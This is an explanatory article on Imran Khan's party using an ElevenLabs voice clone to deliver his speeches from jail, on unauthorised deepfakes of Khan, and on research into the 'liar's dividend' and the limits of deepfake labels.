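PTI could hardly hold rallies in person, so it held one online, a five-hour stream of supporters' speeches on Facebook, X and YouTube. Khan's four-minute message came at the end. PTI said he had sent a shorthand script through his lawyers, according to Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023). Someone expanded the script into full sentences in his rhetorical style, and the party turned the text into spoken Urdu with voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs. It laid the audio over old footage and photographs of Khan, with genuine clips of his earlier speeches before and after. A caption reading "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes" appeared at intervals.

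It is unclear who expanded the script. DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023) says the lawyers did, but DW was condensing agency reports, and the fuller version in Dawn says only that the script came through the lawyers. *In the “Year of Elections,” Is AI on the Ballot?* (Ali, 2024) credits the speech to PTI's digital media team, working from notes the lawyers had smuggled out. Either way, someone other than Khan chose many of the words, and the public had to trust the party about what the notes contained.

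The rally drew more than 4.5 million views across the three platforms. That figure covers the whole stream, so it doesn't show how many people heard Khan's four minutes. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, recorded seven hours of restrictions on social media that night and said they resembled earlier censorship aimed at Khan. Pakistan's telecom regulator said it was investigating, but that access appeared normal overall. Solangi said he had no information about the restrictions.

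Jibran Ilyas, PTI's social media chief, told Dawn that his team had needed 36 attempts in Urdu to get the voice clone to "65pc diction accuracy". He didn't explain how they had measured this, so the figure is best treated as a rough judgement. A business manager in Lahore found the speech unconvincing and its grammar strange, though he credited PTI for trying. Any grammatical errors probably came from the script, because the software only reads out the text it receives. A media worker praised the speech and said no other party used technology as PTI did.

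VOA's *Pakistan’s Electoral Laboratory Shows the Drawbacks and Incentives of AI Technology* states that Khan and PTI at first denied using AI for the video, and that Ilyas later confirmed it. This is almost certainly wrong. The caption was on screen during the broadcast, and Ilyas explained the project to the news agency AFP within a day. Shoaib Shaheen, a PTI spokesman and one of Khan's lawyers, also told the Anadolu agency that the speech was AI-generated, in a report carried by Muscat Daily (2023) on 19 December. VOA gives no source for the denial and may have confused the speech with the essay, for which PTI did deny using AI.

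### How the software copied Khan's voice

Voice-cloning software is trained on recordings of many people to match written words to sounds. A user then supplies recordings of one person, and the software identifies what distinguishes that voice, such as its pitch, tone and accent. It can then read any text aloud in an imitation of that voice, even if the person never spoke, saw or agreed to the words.

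ElevenLabs describes two kinds of voice cloning in an undated guide to its service. "Instant" cloning imitates a voice from a short sample without further training, and users only have to confirm that they have the rights and permissions to clone it. "Professional" cloning trains a dedicated model on at least 30 minutes of clean audio, and the company restricts it to users' own voices. To prove the voice is theirs, users must read a short text aloud within ten seconds, and the company compares that recording with the samples. Anyone who fails five times has to ask the help centre for a manual check.

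Khan could hardly have taken this voice test from jail. For *Former Pakistan PM Imran Khan Uses AI Voice Clone*, McKay asked ElevenLabs how PTI had got past it. The simplest explanation is that PTI used instant cloning, which required only a declaration, though the company could also have approved the clone by hand. Even if Khan had passed the test, that would have shown only that he agreed to the clone, not that he approved a particular script.

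Early in 2024, ElevenLabs began blocking clones of candidates for president or prime minister, starting with those in the United States and Britain, and said that campaigning by impersonating others broke its terms. It was debatable whether this applied to Khan, who had apparently agreed to the imitation. Later that year, ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* banned all political campaigning with the company's tools, as well as mimicking candidates or elected officials. Those rules would have barred PTI from making the December speech with ElevenLabs' software, even with Khan's written permission.

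Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* examined six firms, including ElevenLabs, and found that four did not take basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning.

### The victory speech

On Friday 9 February, the day after the vote, Khan's cloned voice declared victory in a video about a minute long. The Indian newspaper The Tribune reproduced the post from Khan's X account with that date, and the voice thanks supporters for "voting yesterday" in the translation by DailyAI's *Ex-Pakistan Prime Minister Imran Khan declares election victory in AI form* (2024). Sloan (2024), in *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now*, also says that PTI uploaded the speech on Friday, but The New York Times' *Imran Khan’s ‘Victory Speech’ From Jail Shows A.I.’s Peril and Promise* (2024) places it on Saturday 10 February.

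PTI labelled this speech too, describing it in the post's Urdu caption as produced by artificial intelligence. The New York Times also reported a disclaimer in the video itself. Unlike the December caption, this one didn't mention Khan's notes.

The AI speech responded to news only hours old, rejecting Nawaz Sharif's claim of victory and giving running totals of seats. If Khan supplied those passages, someone must have carried his words out of jail within about a day of the polls closing. The party said in general terms that it based the AI speeches on notes he passed to his lawyers, but the reports don't describe a visit that day. He may have sent an outline in advance and left aides to fill in the results.

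Listeners also couldn't tell from the label whether the speech was accurate. PTI used the voice to claim a two-thirds majority, but in the official count PTI-backed candidates won the most seats without reaching a majority. PTI blamed rigging for the difference.

### Fakes that Khan had not approved

On the eve of the election, a fake clip on X had Khan saying that PTI would boycott the vote because it had no hope of justice. The post described it as an audio message from jail, which was plausible because PTI had been releasing such messages for weeks. VOA reported that the clip had more than 175,000 views. PTI disowned it on 7 February and blamed the "controlled media", though it is not known who made it.

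Gandhi (2024), in *AI Voice Clone Of Imran Khan Falsely Claims He Is Boycotting Polls*, ran part of the audio through a detector, which gave a 59 per cent chance that the voice was AI, only slightly better than even. The party's prompt denial is much stronger evidence, since a boycott would have needed its cooperation. On the same day, Khan's account also posted a genuine video, recorded before his arrest, in which he urged people to vote.

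Khan's own side had not always labelled its AI-generated material. In May 2023 his account shared an image of a woman facing riot police. Its creator later said he had made it with the image generator Midjourney. Khalid's *Election Illusions*, an article from Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, cites the episode as an example of how politicians can spread AI content without understanding the consequences.

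Fakes were still spreading in 2026, often among Khan's supporters. In August, an image appeared to show him in bed at a government hospital in Islamabad. One post of it had 581,100 views, according to The Express Tribune's *Imran Khan was not recently taken to PIMS* (2026), a fact-check by the Pakistani project iVerify. The fact-checkers noticed a toilet-paper holder on the wall behind the bed and found SynthID, an invisible watermark that some AI companies add to images made with their tools. The jail and the hospital also told a reporter that they had no record of a recent visit.

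The November fake was harder to dismiss because it depicted a real event. Khan's lawyers met him in Adiala on 11 November, and supporters then shared an AI-generated picture of the meeting. The Express Tribune's *Viral visuals of Imran Khan meeting his lawyers in Adiala jail* (2026) found 235,949 views on one post. A provincial law minister shared a video version on TikTok that drew more than 614,000 views. iVerify again found a SynthID watermark in the image. The other detection tools were less consistent, and one rated the image 99 per cent likely to be a deepfake but only 1.2 per cent AI-generated.

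No recent photographs of Khan had come out of the jail, which helps explain the demand for these images and also made them harder to check.

### Comparing the speeches, the essay and the boycott clip

| Item | Khan's consent | What the audience was told | Who wrote the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| December speech | PTI said he supplied notes | AI voice, based on his notes | Someone working from his notes |
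| Victory speech | PTI said its AI speeches used his notes | Produced by AI | Unclear |
| *Economist* essay | He claimed it four days after publication | That he wrote it from prison | Disputed |
| Boycott clip | None | That it was his message from jail | Unknown |

The essay and the December speech may have been produced in much the same way, with Khan supplying points and others turning them into prose. The main difference is that PTI described the process for the speech, whereas readers of the essay saw only a byline. The evidence that Khan accepted the essay is better in one respect, because he told reporters himself that he owned it. For the speeches, the public mostly had the party's word, although he also talked to reporters about a coming speech without objecting to the method.

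James Schwemlein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, told VOA that Khan's approval made PTI's use of AI legitimate. By that standard, the boycott clip was illegitimate because Khan had not approved it, but the essay was legitimate if he approved the text, whether an aide or a chatbot drafted it.

The voice speeches probably made it easier to believe that the essay was written with AI. They had shown that PTI used AI, that Khan's notes could get out of jail, and that other people expanded them. Some people may also have first come across the essay in the AI-generated video of Khan reading it. But no survey measured whether any of this changed people's minds.

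The speeches do not seem to have prompted the charge, since Solangi took it up only after newspapers reported Khan's supposed admission. But if reporters mistook Khan's remark about his next speech for one about the essay, the speeches accidentally led to the charge.

The speeches were also poor evidence that AI wrote the essay. Voice-cloning software turns text into sound, but writing the essay would have required a program that composes text. Solangi also could not cite the December speech without weakening his earlier claim that nothing had come out of the jail, because Khan's notes for the speech had.

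### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also make it easier to dismiss real material. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". A politician caught on tape, for example, can say the tape is a deepfake and hope that enough people believe the claim.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether this works in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants saw text or, in two experiments, video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive. In most experiments, some participants then saw no response, while others saw a made-up statement from the politician calling the story false. One version of the statement stressed that nobody could know what was true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

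False denials raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in text. Across the experiments, denials that stressed uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and those that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21, which political psychologists would consider a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of people who read about the scandal with no response opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a denial.

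Denials of video evidence produced a gain in only one of four tests, of 0.14 standard deviations. In that test, run just after the 2022 American elections, the denial blamed opponents. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people think video is harder to fake and so find it harder to dismiss, though they note that the denials of video and text also used different wording.

People's reasons for forgiving the politician are less clear. In the last experiment, 44 per cent believed the scandal when the politician stayed silent, and 35 or 36 per cent believed it after a denial. Earlier experiments with vaguer questions found no such drop. Calling the scandal fake did not work significantly better than a plain denial, so some of the dividend may come from denial alone.

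Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake led to higher leadership ratings than an apology did. They showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and suggested that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, they rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after an apology. Those who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

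This doesn't directly contradict the American results, because Grohmann and colleagues did not test silence. An apology confirms the scandal, so part of the gap may be due to harm done by the apology itself. The participants, mostly students, also had no prior loyalty to the politicians. Loyalty matters in practice. Barari, Lucas and Munger found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) that people often mistook authentic scandal videos for deepfakes when the politician was from their own party.

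A politician's claim that a recording is fake can also be widely disbelieved. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied replies to Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician who falsely said in 2023 that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Of 105 popular comments, 91.4 per cent expressed distrust of his statement and 1.9 per cent accepted it. Many commenters thought the AI of the time could not have produced the overlapping voices and inside jokes, and others didn't trust Ardol. Popular comments on X are not a fair sample of the Sudanese public, but they show how much a speaker's reputation can affect whether people believe such a claim.

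Khan's essay was text, the form that the American participants were most willing to dismiss, and it gave readers no voice or face to judge. This may have helped Solangi. Otherwise, the episode differs from the usual pattern, seen in the experiments and in Sudan, in which politicians disown their own words to escape blame. Pakistan's government disputed the authorship of an essay that Khan said was his.

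None of these experiments tested such a case. Solangi had something to gain if readers discounted the essay, but he was disputing its authorship with Khan, who was best placed to say who wrote it. The word "liar" also does not fit Solangi well, since he may have believed what he said, and software may have helped with the text. His AI claim still drew attention away from the essay's complaints about the election.

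### The argument over the clones

The best argument for the clones is that the state had silenced a major politician during an election. Ilyas said the purpose was "to get over the suppression". Usama Khilji, the digital rights expert who later commented on the essay, told Ali the speech was an effective way around the party's persecution. If voters have a right to hear from the leader of a large party, a labelled imitation based on his notes serves that right better than silence.

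But PTI could have had an aide read the notes aloud. Ilyas told Ali that the team used the clone because it wanted the audience to feel that Khan was there, with a disclaimer that the voice was artificial. That is a legitimate aim in a campaign, where a leader's presence matters, but it means the imitation was meant to move people as well as inform them.

Nighat Dad, who runs the Digital Rights Foundation, asked how politically charged voters with little experience of digital media would tell genuine recordings from synthetic ones. She warned that AI could erode their trust in everything they saw. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the New York Times that Khan's speech served a good end but also undermined "our belief in the things we see and hear".

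Ilyas answered such worries by saying that people could tell the voice wasn't real. This defence was weak because it relied on the clone being poor, and his own team had made 36 attempts to improve it. The boycott clip showed that others could use the same kind of message to keep PTI's voters at home. PTI did not cause that fake, which anyone with recordings of Khan could have made, but the party probably made it more believable by getting supporters used to hearing a synthetic Khan speak from jail.

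The label was a better defence, though labels have limits. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments in which people watched an invented confession, some after a warning that it was a deepfake. In the second, 275 participants rated the man's guilt on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.14 among those who saw the fake without a warning, 0.62 among those who were warned, and −0.29 among those who saw a version with the confession drowned out. The warning helped a lot, but even people who believed it were influenced by the video. The fictional set-up may have encouraged some of them to treat the confession as part of the story.

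Those viewers had a reason to ignore the fake confession, but PTI wanted its audience to take the speech as Khan's message. Its label therefore had to make clear that the voice was artificial and the message was his. The December caption did this only in writing, so the many Pakistanis who cannot read would have missed it, as would anyone who heard just the audio. A spoken notice at the start of the speech would have reached both groups.
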